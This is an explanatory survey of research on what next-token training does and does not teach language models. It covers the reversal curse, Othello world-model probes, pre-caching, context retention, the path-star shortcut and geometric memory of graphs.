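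In the opposite direction, accuracy was 0.1% and 0%. When the training text put the name first, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. The paraphrases didn't help, because they all kept the original order. Including facts about other celebrities in both orders didn't help either.

"B is A" is shorthand for the same fact stated in reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a valid statement. A fair test has to use the correct inverse relation, so the reverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

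The training loss explains why the reverse is missing. Suppose a sentence consists of a name A, some linking words r and a description B. Its total loss is

−log P(A) − log P(r | A) − log P(B | A, r)

Answering the reverse question requires P(A | B, r′), where r′ expresses the inverse relation. The loss on this sentence does not include that probability, so a wrong value is not penalised. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on the sentence may add information about B to the network's representation of A, but that there is no corresponding reason for it to add information about A to the representation of B. They call the update "myopic" because it does not depend on having to predict A from B in the future.

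People often state the same fact in both orders, so a model that had learned this general pattern would make "B is A" more probable after training on "A is B". This would lower its loss on later text, but the models in these experiments did not apply the pattern when learning new facts.

A model can use a fact without seeing it in varied wording if the fact is in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the whole set of celebrity facts as context, and it chose the right names almost every time. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, its accuracy was near zero. Since the model can draw the inference from context, the failure lies in how training stores the fact.

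This suggests drawing the inferences before training. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training text, then fine-tuned on the original text plus these additions. Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to nearly the level reached when the text was in the prompt. Much of this gain may come simply from training on the reversed statements.

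Ordinary pretraining text states some facts in both directions and others in only one. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified 79% of them. When they named those parents and asked for the celebrity child, it was right only 33% of the time. They could not check the training data, but it probably names Tom Cruise first and then his mother far more often than the reverse. A larger corpus may not solve this, because it would still contain many facts that people rarely mention.

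Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the word order within names and other chosen phrases. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones. The loss function was unchanged, but when a text says "A is B", the reversed copy trains the model to predict A after seeing B.

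### Does fixing the reversal produce one general fact?

A model that answers in both directions might have a single representation of the fact, or it might have stored the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide parts of a sentence. The first was BERT's, and in the second, the model sees a sentence with a part hidden and then predicts the complete sentence from left to right. On the fictitious celebrities, these methods reached 86.4% and 45.0% accuracy on reversals, while ordinary training stayed near zero. When the researchers never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero with both methods.

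The networks' internal activity for a fact was far from their activity for its reverse, and a linear probe could not reliably tell such pairs from other pairs of facts. This suggests that the networks had learned to answer reversed questions while storing each fact and its reverse separately, although a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection between the two.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved performance on reversals without training on them. They added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about Alice's husband. A pretrained model with 1 billion parameters then succeeded on up to 50% of reversals, compared with almost none when trained only on the original facts.

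They also proved why this can work for a very simple transformer. The connections between names can be pictured as a table with Alice and Bob as both rows and columns. The original fact fills in the connection from Alice to Bob, and the identity statements fill in the connection from each name to itself. Gradient training tends towards the table that is simplest, in a precise mathematical sense, among those that fit these statements, and this table also connects Bob to Alice. Without the identity statements, the simplest table gives every possible wife the same score.

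The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the network starts with part of the rule it needs. The result also fits poorly with an experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues. When they never hid the name, their second method still required the network to predict it, but the name was already in the input. That task resembles an identity statement, yet it produced no reversals.

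Real facts also come with related facts, which may help a model use them. Lampinen and colleagues wrote short articles about 110 categories with nonsense names, arranged like real animals and objects. After ordinary fine-tuning on these articles, the model did better than chance on reversals. They suggest that a model can use other facts to make the connection indirectly. For example, if it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can use the wings as a clue that eagles are birds, even if it has never seen the reversed sentence.

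## Does next-token training build representations that the next token does not need?

Training on "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A", because the loss on that sentence never requires it. Similarly, a network might not represent facts about its context that it doesn't need for the next token. Suppose a story says that Ana locked the back door "and went upstairs". The locked door hardly helps to predict "and", but a page later it may determine how a burglar gets in. If a network's internal activity encoded only what the next token requires, it could do well on most text and still fail when a story developed in an unusual way.

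A transformer can go back to the sentence about the door when it becomes relevant, because the earlier tokens are still in its context. But it has a limited number of layers to do this, so it helps if the network has already computed some of what it needs at earlier positions.

### Three routes for the training signal

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how training can produce such early computation. A feature here is a quantity that a linear function can extract from a network's activity at one position and layer. It is useless for the next token if that token can be predicted perfectly without computing it.

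Training can still favour a feature that does not help predict the next token, because the loss adds up the prediction errors at every position in the text. Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways training can produce a feature. In direct learning, the feature helps predict the next token. In pre-caching, it helps predict a later token, since later positions can use the activity at earlier ones through attention. In circuit sharing, the feature is useful at some other position, and the network also computes it at this one because it uses the same weights at every position.

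The routes correspond to three parts of the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. Let g_j be the gradient of the loss on the prediction at position j. Let s_j be the same gradient when the calculation treats the activity at position i, in the layer being studied, as a constant, so that no signal passes through it. Then

Σ g_j = (g_i − s_i) + Σ (g_j − s_j) + Σ s_j

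where the middle sum covers only positions after i. The first term is the direct part, the second is the pre-cached part and the third is the shared part. Predictions before position i do not depend on the activity there, so for them g_j and s_j are equal.

This equation is exact, but it does not show which part of the gradient produced a given feature. To measure that, Rofin and colleagues train a network, fit linear probes to the trained network, and then repeat the training with the same starting weights and data order. At each step of the second run, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form. They add these amounts over all steps to get that part's influence.

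### Blocking the routes

Researchers can also block a route and see what the network fails to learn. Myopic training blocks pre-caching by cutting every training signal from the loss at one position to the activity at another. Later positions can still use earlier activity, but training no longer shapes that activity to reduce the loss at those positions. Untied training blocks circuit sharing by using one set of weights before a chosen position and another set after it.

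Rofin and colleagues tried both on two small tasks. Each sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In the Majority task, each of the next ten tokens is the most frequent token in the first ten, with ties broken at random. In Conditioned Majority, each is the token that most often followed "A". A two-layer network can solve the second task with a mechanism like an induction head, in which the first layer marks the positions just after an "A".

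| Training | Accuracy on Majority | Accuracy on Conditioned Majority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Untied | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic and untied | 96% | 76% |

The marks for "A" don't help predict the next token at the positions where the network makes them, because that token is random. They help only at later positions, so without pre-caching, training does not push the network to learn them. Majority takes only one step, which the network can learn from the positions where the answer matters.

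Blocking both routes also made it much harder for probes to find the relevant features among the first ten tokens. But in Conditioned Majority, the features were easier to find with untied weights than with ordinary training. Rofin and colleagues suggest that the shared signal led the ordinary network to a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known example of a network encoding information not stated in its training text involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict each move from the moves before it. The training data listed only the squares played, so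 the network had no direct information about the colours of the discs or the shape of the board.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, its error rate was still 0.02%. The network could not have memorised these games, although some of the boards in them were not new, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

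Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified more than 20%, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way.

The problem was the labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes are almost perfect if they label discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This coding suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it is stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. A disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for colour would also have to account for whose turn it is.

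The network also uses this encoding. Li and colleagues changed its internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler version, in which adding a single direction to the activity made the network treat an empty square as occupied. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and matched their features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

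### Testing for a world model

A network can predict legal moves without tracking the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four variant in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It makes mistakes only when a column is full.

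Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They treat a world as a set of states, such as board positions, with rules for moving between them. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, so the same continuations should be possible after both. The network fails if it accepts a continuation after one sequence and rejects it after the other. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states, so some continuations may be possible after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network correctly accepts after that sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations accepted by the network after only one sequence that are in fact possible after only that sequence.

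They applied the tests to the Othello networks from Li and colleagues, including one trained on games from human championships. They also trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained some on only the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest under varying traffic conditions, and others on random walks through the streets.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
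|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi routes with varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi networks scored well on the usual measures. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal, and probes recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The network trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, it completed only 69% of journeys with valid directions, and when they replaced 10%, only 8%. The network trained on random walks still completed nearly all journeys under the same replacements.

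In Othello, the network trained on championship games failed almost as quickly after unexpected moves, while the one trained on random games continued to play legally. The tests therefore showed only the championship version of OthelloGPT to be fragile, although the claim is often made about OthelloGPT in general. The championship version was trained on about 112,000 games and the random version on 20 million, so the amount of data could explain the difference. The taxi results suggest that variety matters too. Training on routes with varying traffic used about ten times as many sequences as training on the shortest routes, and a larger network, but the scores hardly changed. Random walks include parts of the map and combinations of turns that efficient routes avoid.

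The scores depend on a threshold, because a language model gives every continuation some probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens had a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises this dependence and proposes a threshold-free method based on adversarial sequences. It also warns that a successful probe can wrongly suggest that a network's world model is sound.

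### Different boards, same moves

The network trained on random games also has a weakness. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how Othello networks learn something new about the board. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and examined how it labelled other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board, but often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

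The second measure runs from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. The pretrained transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards that allowed different moves, but only 0.458 on pairs that allowed the same ones. It tended to treat different boards as alike when they allowed the same moves. A transformer that learned the labels from random starting weights distinguished boards better overall, scoring 0.84 against the pretrained model's 0.62, so pretraining seems to have made this problem worse.

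Yet pretraining taught the network something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to determine which colour had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network without pretraining. The test with arbitrary labels was also narrow, because it used 210 ten-move openings, all rearrangements of the same moves.

They found a more extreme case in astronomy. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The search produced a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems instead of Newton's law. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the law.

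A network may not need to represent the force to predict an orbit. Each simulated planet followed an ellipse, so a network could continue the curve from past positions, as Kepler did before Newton. The result shows that accurate prediction did not produce a representation suited to Newton's law, but this training did little to encourage one.

### Why irrelevant squares are still encoded

The three routes explain both the success of the Othello probes and the confusion between boards. Rofin and colleagues trained a smaller network on random games and classed each occupied square as relevant if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and irrelevant otherwise. Probes recovered the relevant squares more accurately at every layer, and the gap grew towards the output.

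They then calculated how much each route influenced the two groups. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a positive number means the route helped form the feature.

| Route | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

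Direct learning had no clear effect on irrelevant squares, so the network encodes them less well. Pre-caching and circuit sharing still improved their encoding, and most of the improvement came from circuit sharing. A square that doesn't affect one move often affects another, in the same game or a different one, and the network uses the same weights to compute the colour of its disc each time. When Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching, the network predicted moves less accurately and its encoding of the board was much weaker.

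The evidence comes from one training run of one small network and includes influence measurements only for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Results for individual squares were noisy. The explanation still fits the earlier findings well. A probe can recover most of the board because nearly every square matters at some point, while further training on arbitrary labels can reveal the weaker encoding of squares that do not matter now.

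### From board games to text

Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching matters for language by training tiny models on children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss by about 30%, so these models depended heavily on computation done at earlier positions. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as accurate as with ordinary training, which suggests that the models learned simple syntax mainly because it helps predict the next token. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far through the story the model was.

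Tracing the routes requires training a model twice, which takes too much compute for large language models. For Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation, removing one feature at a time from the finished model's activity and comparing the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Removing a feature linked to class and method definitions in computer code affected later predictions about 13,700 times as much as the next one. For a feature linked to web page code, the ratio was 0.002. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were especially common at both extremes. The method shows how the finished model uses a feature, but not how training produced it.

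A feature's large effect on later tokens does not mean that the model is planning ahead. Rofin and colleagues trained a linear predictor to guess tokens beyond the next one, using Gemma's activity at a single position. The predictor relied less on features that strongly affected later tokens than on features that mainly affected the next token. They conclude that such guesses work because neighbouring tokens often require similar features.

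Direct tests of world models in large language models have given poor results, though the models tested are no longer recent. Vafa and colleagues used logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that it often gave different answers about whether a further clue was possible when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open. In the later study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. Their training text almost certainly includes Newton's law, so they more likely failed to recognise where it applied than lacked it. The test covered only five solar systems.

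### How much of the context does a model keep?

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) argues that next-token prediction does little to train a model to keep full information about its context. Predicting one token usually requires only a few of the earlier tokens, and many different contexts can lead to the same prediction. A model can therefore discard most of its input without increasing its loss.

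Badger measured how much of the input a model retains by training a second network to reconstruct the whole input from the model's last-layer activity at the last token. For contexts of 512 tokens, the second network recovered about 5.0% of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.7% from an untrained one, and at least 33% from one trained to reproduce its input. Larger pretrained models did little better. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the second network recovered 5.3% of the tokens in 512-token contexts, though it recovered 35% in 16-token contexts.

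This does not contradict the Othello results, because Badger examined the output of the last layer, where extra information is least useful to a transformer. Later positions can use the activity in earlier layers, but the last layer's output is used only to predict the next token, so pre-caching can't improve a feature there. Even in OthelloGPT, the nonlinear probes' error rate rose from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth and last. An Othello board also contains far less information to recover than 512 tokens of web text.

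A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Badger built models that replace each earlier chunk of text with a single list of numbers. Later predictions depend on these lists, so the training signal from those predictions could shape them. Next-token training still produced lists with little information. When the text repeated itself, the model predicted the repeated tokens with 43.7% accuracy, hardly better than its 43.2% on ordinary text. After Badger added copying to the training objective, accuracy rose to 86.1% on repeated text and fell only to 42.1% on ordinary text. The models therefore had room for much more information about their context than next-token training had led them to keep.

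## When does next-token training teach a shortcut instead of the rule?

Badger's networks discarded most of their context, which they rarely needed to predict the next token. Next-token training can also fail when the missing information would clearly lower the loss. To show this, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small path-finding task that a person can solve in seconds. The networks they trained on it did no better than guessing.

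### One hard step

The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms lead away from one central node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

```
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The network sees the nine connections as a shuffled list, followed by the start and end of the path it has to find:

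2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 4→8, 10→6, 1→3, 4→9, 8→2, 5→10; from 4 to 7

The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards from the end: 2 leads to 7, 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8. Each example has new random numbers in a new order, so remembering one graph does not help with the next.

During training, the network predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in its context, which is called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 2, the context already contains "4, 8", so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 8. It can find 7 in the same way. An induction head can do this without using the named end of the path. The network needs the named end only for the first step, to choose the right one of the three connections that start with 4.

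Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. They trained two transformers and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The networks found about 49% of the paths when the graphs had two arms of five nodes each, counting the centre, and about 20% when they had five arms, roughly what random guessing would give in each case.

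The networks had learned to follow connections but not to choose the correct arm. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first step, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it was the one requested. To check whether generalisation would come late in training, as in grokking, they trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data, but the longer training did not help.

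### Why the loss does not teach the first step

The right method does give a lower loss than the shortcut here. A network that guesses between two arms has a loss of 1 bit on every path, and with five arms the loss is 2.3 bits. The nearest-noun rule for verbs persists because it rarely fails, but the path shortcut leaves a large error in every example. The networks eventually removed this error on most of the training graphs, but only by fitting details that did not carry over to new graphs.

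Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to lost training signal. The later nodes on the path could have helped the network learn to trace it backwards, because each is an intermediate result of that method. But once the shortcut predicts them correctly, they contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the network has to learn the whole backward trace from the loss on a single token.

Suppose each of three backward steps could use any of ten operations, and only one of the 1,000 combinations gives the right first node. If all the others do no better than guessing, training provides no signal that a combination is nearly right. Each extra step also multiplies the number of combinations by ten. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search grows exponentially under assumptions of this kind. They also note that a network already biased towards repeating one operation would have only ten possibilities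 to try. The proof therefore shows why predicting the first node can be very hard to learn, but not that a network could never learn it.

They tested this explanation by removing the later steps and fine-tuning GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step. It was right 50.2% of the time with two arms and 18.9% with five, which is close to guessing. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut, and the shortcut removes the help that the other steps might have given.

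Training on more graphs of the same kind does not solve the problem, because the shortcut works on every one of them. The later steps still don't train the network to trace the path, and the first step is still an all-or-nothing problem. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy on two-arm graphs at every data size tested. Very small graphs are a trivial exception, because a large enough training set covers every possible arrangement and the network can memorise them all.

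### Changing what the network has to predict

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two other ways of training on the same graphs. In one, the network had to write the path backwards, starting from the named end. In the other, which they call teacherless training, they replaced the answer in the context with blanks, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large found the following percentages of paths:

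| Training | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 | 49.2 |
| First step only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 50.4 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Path reversed | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Reversing the path makes the shortcut correct, because only one connection leads into each node on an arm. The model is still trained by next-token prediction, and it solves the task almost perfectly. Teacherless training keeps the original order but removes the shortcut. With it, the network learned to predict the nodes nearest the end first, then those closer to the start. But this objective is much harder to fit, and the smaller networks trained from scratch failed on all but the simplest graph.

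A milder change is enough for the simplest graph, which has two arms. Huang and colleagues trained networks to predict several upcoming tokens at once from each position, although the networks still wrote their answers one token at a time. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy on two-arm graphs from 50% to 100% with half a million examples. For a simplified two-layer transformer on a three-node path, they prove that this objective causes the first layer to attend to the end node and the second to find the node that leads to it. The extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal, whereas ordinary training mixes the signals for the two layers.

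Predicting further ahead also helped on other problems. When the network had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, its accuracy was 10.4% with ordinary training and 87.5% when it predicted seven tokens at once. The gain was much smaller on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, where accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Networks that fill in hidden tokens in any order can also solve the task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on five-arm graphs, but training was unstable and depended on the random seed. It attributes the instability to hiding tokens at random, which spreads training over all orders when only the backward order gives a reliable training signal.

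Results for these alternatives are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the amount of training data, although more data does not make ordinary training succeed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that two existing methods did worse when trained on the original 200,000 graphs than their inventors had reported when training on new graphs in every batch.

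### Changing the text instead

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed only the training text, not the network or the next-token loss. In half of the examples, they inserted a copy of a later part of the path before the first step, between two special markers. The copied part might be the node just before the end, which the network can find from a single connection and then use to work out the first step.

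They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B this way on 200,000 graphs. With ordinary training, the model found 50%, 20% and 5% of the paths in graphs with two, five and twenty arms of five nodes, respectively. After training on the altered text, it found all of them, even without first writing a later part of the path. In graphs with two arms of ten nodes, it still found only about 50% of the paths when it answered directly, but it found 91% when it first wrote an intermediate goal of its own.

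The larger Llama 3.2 3B solved the graphs with two and five short arms after ordinary next-token training, though it still guessed on the other two. So the failure doesn't always occur, even with the original text and objective. Thankaraj and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at computing early what they need to predict later tokens. Pretraining may also have taught the model operations that a small network would have to learn from scratch.

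Frydenlund varied how the task presents the graph, using small transformers trained from scratch on 2 million examples, with 11 runs per setting. When the connections were fully shuffled, no run of an ordinary left-to-right model succeeded. When Frydenlund shuffled the arms but kept the connections within each arm in order, all runs succeeded with two arms, but only one of the 11 did with five. When Frydenlund also put the question before the graph, all runs succeeded with up to five arms. With the question first but the connections fully shuffled, no run succeeded.

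But keeping each arm in order allows another shortcut. Frydenlund shows that a transformer can find the named end in the list and jump back a fixed number of positions to the first node of its arm. This works without tracing the path, but would presumably fail if the arms had different lengths.

Frydenlund also found that a random training set almost never contains the same graph with two different ends, because 100 possible node numbers and two arms of five nodes give about 10^18 combinations of graph and end. A network can then fit the first step using accidental features of each graph. Adding copies of each graph with different ends reduced overfitting in the left-to-right models, but they still did not solve the shuffled task. Some models that could read the graph in both directions did solve it, although they still wrote the path left to right with teacher forcing. With three arms and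 two extra copies per graph, 45% of their runs succeeded.

### Is the objective or the task at fault?

Frydenlund concludes that teacher forcing causes the failure only when combined with a strictly left-to-right network and a shuffled graph, and doubts that the problem extends to tasks without these features. The models that read in both directions occasionally succeeded, which supports this. Frydenlund also proves that a left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so the failure occurs because training doesn't find one.

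But the objective still matters. Huang and colleagues solved the task with the same graph and left-to-right network by adding one prediction to the training objective. The next-token objective removes the intermediate training signal, and the design of the task makes the remaining step very hard to learn without that signal.

A second task from Huang and colleagues separates the two influences. They replaced the star with a binary tree, in which every node before the end has two branches. The correct earlier steps no longer reveal the next one, and ordinary training improved as they added data or enlarged the network. The tree probably also gives the network easier versions of the same problem, because it has to look only one step ahead near the end of a path and one step further for each earlier choice. The star gives it only the longest version. Predicting several tokens still did better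 than ordinary training in most settings, so removing the shortcut does not remove every disadvantage of the ordinary objective.

We don't know how often ordinary text resembles the star. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest plot twists as an example, because an author plans the resolution before writing the conflict that leads to it. They conjecture that a model that learns to predict the resolution from the earlier events may never learn to plan those events, but say it is unclear whether the failure affects routine text generation. Thankaraj and colleagues trained a model on simple children's stories altered with their method. The alteration gave no visible benefit when the model wrote without a stated goal, and GPT-4 preferred its stories to those of an ordinarily trained model in only 40% of comparisons.

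### The same graph in the weights

Next-token training gives a very different result when the graph never appears in the context. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained each network on one fixed path-star graph. In some training examples, the network had to predict a neighbour of a given node, and together these examples covered every connection. In others, it had to predict the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. The researchers held out the path examples for some arms as tests, so the network had seen every connection on a test path but never the whole path.

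The networks found unseen paths of six to ten steps in graphs with thousands of arms, sometimes with 100% accuracy. To check whether the later steps had helped, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed them and trained only on the individual connections and the first steps of 75% of the paths. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the networks still predicted the first step for unseen ends with up to 100% accuracy.

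This is surprising if a network stores each connection separately. To answer from a ten-step arm, it would have to recall the nodes one at a time, backwards from the end, before writing its first token. Networks failed to learn the same kind of chain when the graph was in the context.

### Two ways to store a connection

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by distinguishing two kinds of memory. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of node u, which is the list of numbers that represents it in the network. In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels, and a separate matrix W records which nodes are connected. The score for v as the next node after u is

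Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all connections

If the embeddings are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the score is 1 for connected nodes and 0 for all others. In geometric memory, there is no separate table, and the score comes from the embeddings alone:

Φ(u)·Φ(v)

The network therefore has to give related nodes similar embeddings. Take a graph of five nodes with centre R and two arms, R–A–B and R–C–D. Suppose a geometric memory gives each node just one number: 0.95 for B, 0.59 for A, 0 for R, −0.59 for C and −0.95 for D. The scores between B and the other nodes are then:

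| Node | Steps from B | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −0.56 |
| D | 4 | 0 | −0.90 |

The associative scores show only that A is next to B. The geometric scores also show that D is further from B than C is, although no training example includes B with C or D. To find the first step from R towards B, the network can compare A and C with B and choose A. If the arms had ten steps, the associative scores would be zero for both first nodes, but a good geometric memory would still give a higher score to the one on the arm leading to the target. The network could then choose the first step with a single comparison instead of recalling a long chain of links.

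One number per node is too few to record every connection. For example, R has a score of zero with every node, so a real network needs more numbers per node. The networks that stored the large graphs used about 400. In these networks, the embedding of an arm's end was generally closer to that of its own first node than to those of other arms' first nodes. Fixing the embeddings at arbitrary values rules out a geometric memory, and it made networks fail at the first-step task, so they do seem to rely on this arrangement.

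### Why would a network arrange its memory this way?

The arrangement that makes paths easy to find also appeared when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks only on individual connections, so path questions aren't needed to produce it. After further training on first steps alone, these networks had high accuracy on unseen paths.

The networks also had enough capacity to store the connections as a table. According to an earlier theoretical result, a layer as wide as theirs can store about 160,000 connections, while a star graph with 50,000 nodes has about 100,000, counting both directions. On very small graphs, networks with fixed embeddings learned all the connections associatively, but the same networks arranged their embeddings geometrically when they were free to change them. Wide networks still did so without weight decay and dropout.

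The geometric solution also takes longer to find. On a small star, a wide network stored the connections associatively after two training steps but took about 100 to develop the geometry.

Explanations of grokking suggest that training might later favour the geometry if it were more compact than the associative solution. But these connections, unlike sums, follow no rule that would let a network infer one from the others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue informally that for sparse graphs such as stars, the associative solution is at most twice as complex as the geometric one, and in some designs equally complex. By this argument, the geometry is not much more compact, though they accept that a subtler measure of complexity might still explain why training favours it.

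Their own account starts from a much simpler network, which has only embeddings and no layer that could store a table. It scores two nodes by the dot product of their embeddings. When they trained it on single connections with the cross-entropy loss, its embeddings came to follow the broadest patterns in the graph. They call this tendency a spectral bias because the patterns are eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph.

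The five numbers above are one of these patterns. For each node, the calculation subtracts the node's number from each neighbour's number and adds up the differences. For B this gives 0.59 − 0.95 = −0.36, and for A it gives (0.95 − 0.59) + (0 − 0.59) = −0.23. For every node, the result is about −0.38 times the node's own number. A pattern that the calculation only rescales is an eigenvector. The multiplier is close to zero for patterns that change slowly along the graph and more negative for those that jump between neighbours. The slow patterns show which nodes belong to the same region, even if they are many steps apart.

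Earlier theories explained this bias by a limit on the number of embedding dimensions, by added penalties or by training on distant pairs. The simple network showed the bias without any of these, even with 100 embedding dimensions for fewer than 100 nodes. Training gradually removed the rapidly changing patterns from the embeddings until the updates vanished. Noroozizadeh and colleagues only partly prove why this happens. They conjecture that transformers have the same bias mixed with some associative memory, which would explain why transformer embeddings are less orderly. But the simple network can't store a table, so its behaviour doesn't explain why a transformer that can store one develops a geometry instead.

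### What the training data had to contain

For large graphs, the method worked only when the training data stated each connection in both directions. Otherwise the networks showed the reversal curse, the failure to recall "B is A" after training on "A is B". On smaller graphs, a geometry could form without the reversed connections. Training on individual connections may matter too. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks trained only on whole paths could not go beyond the paths and parts of paths they had seen, even in graphs with fewer than 500 nodes.

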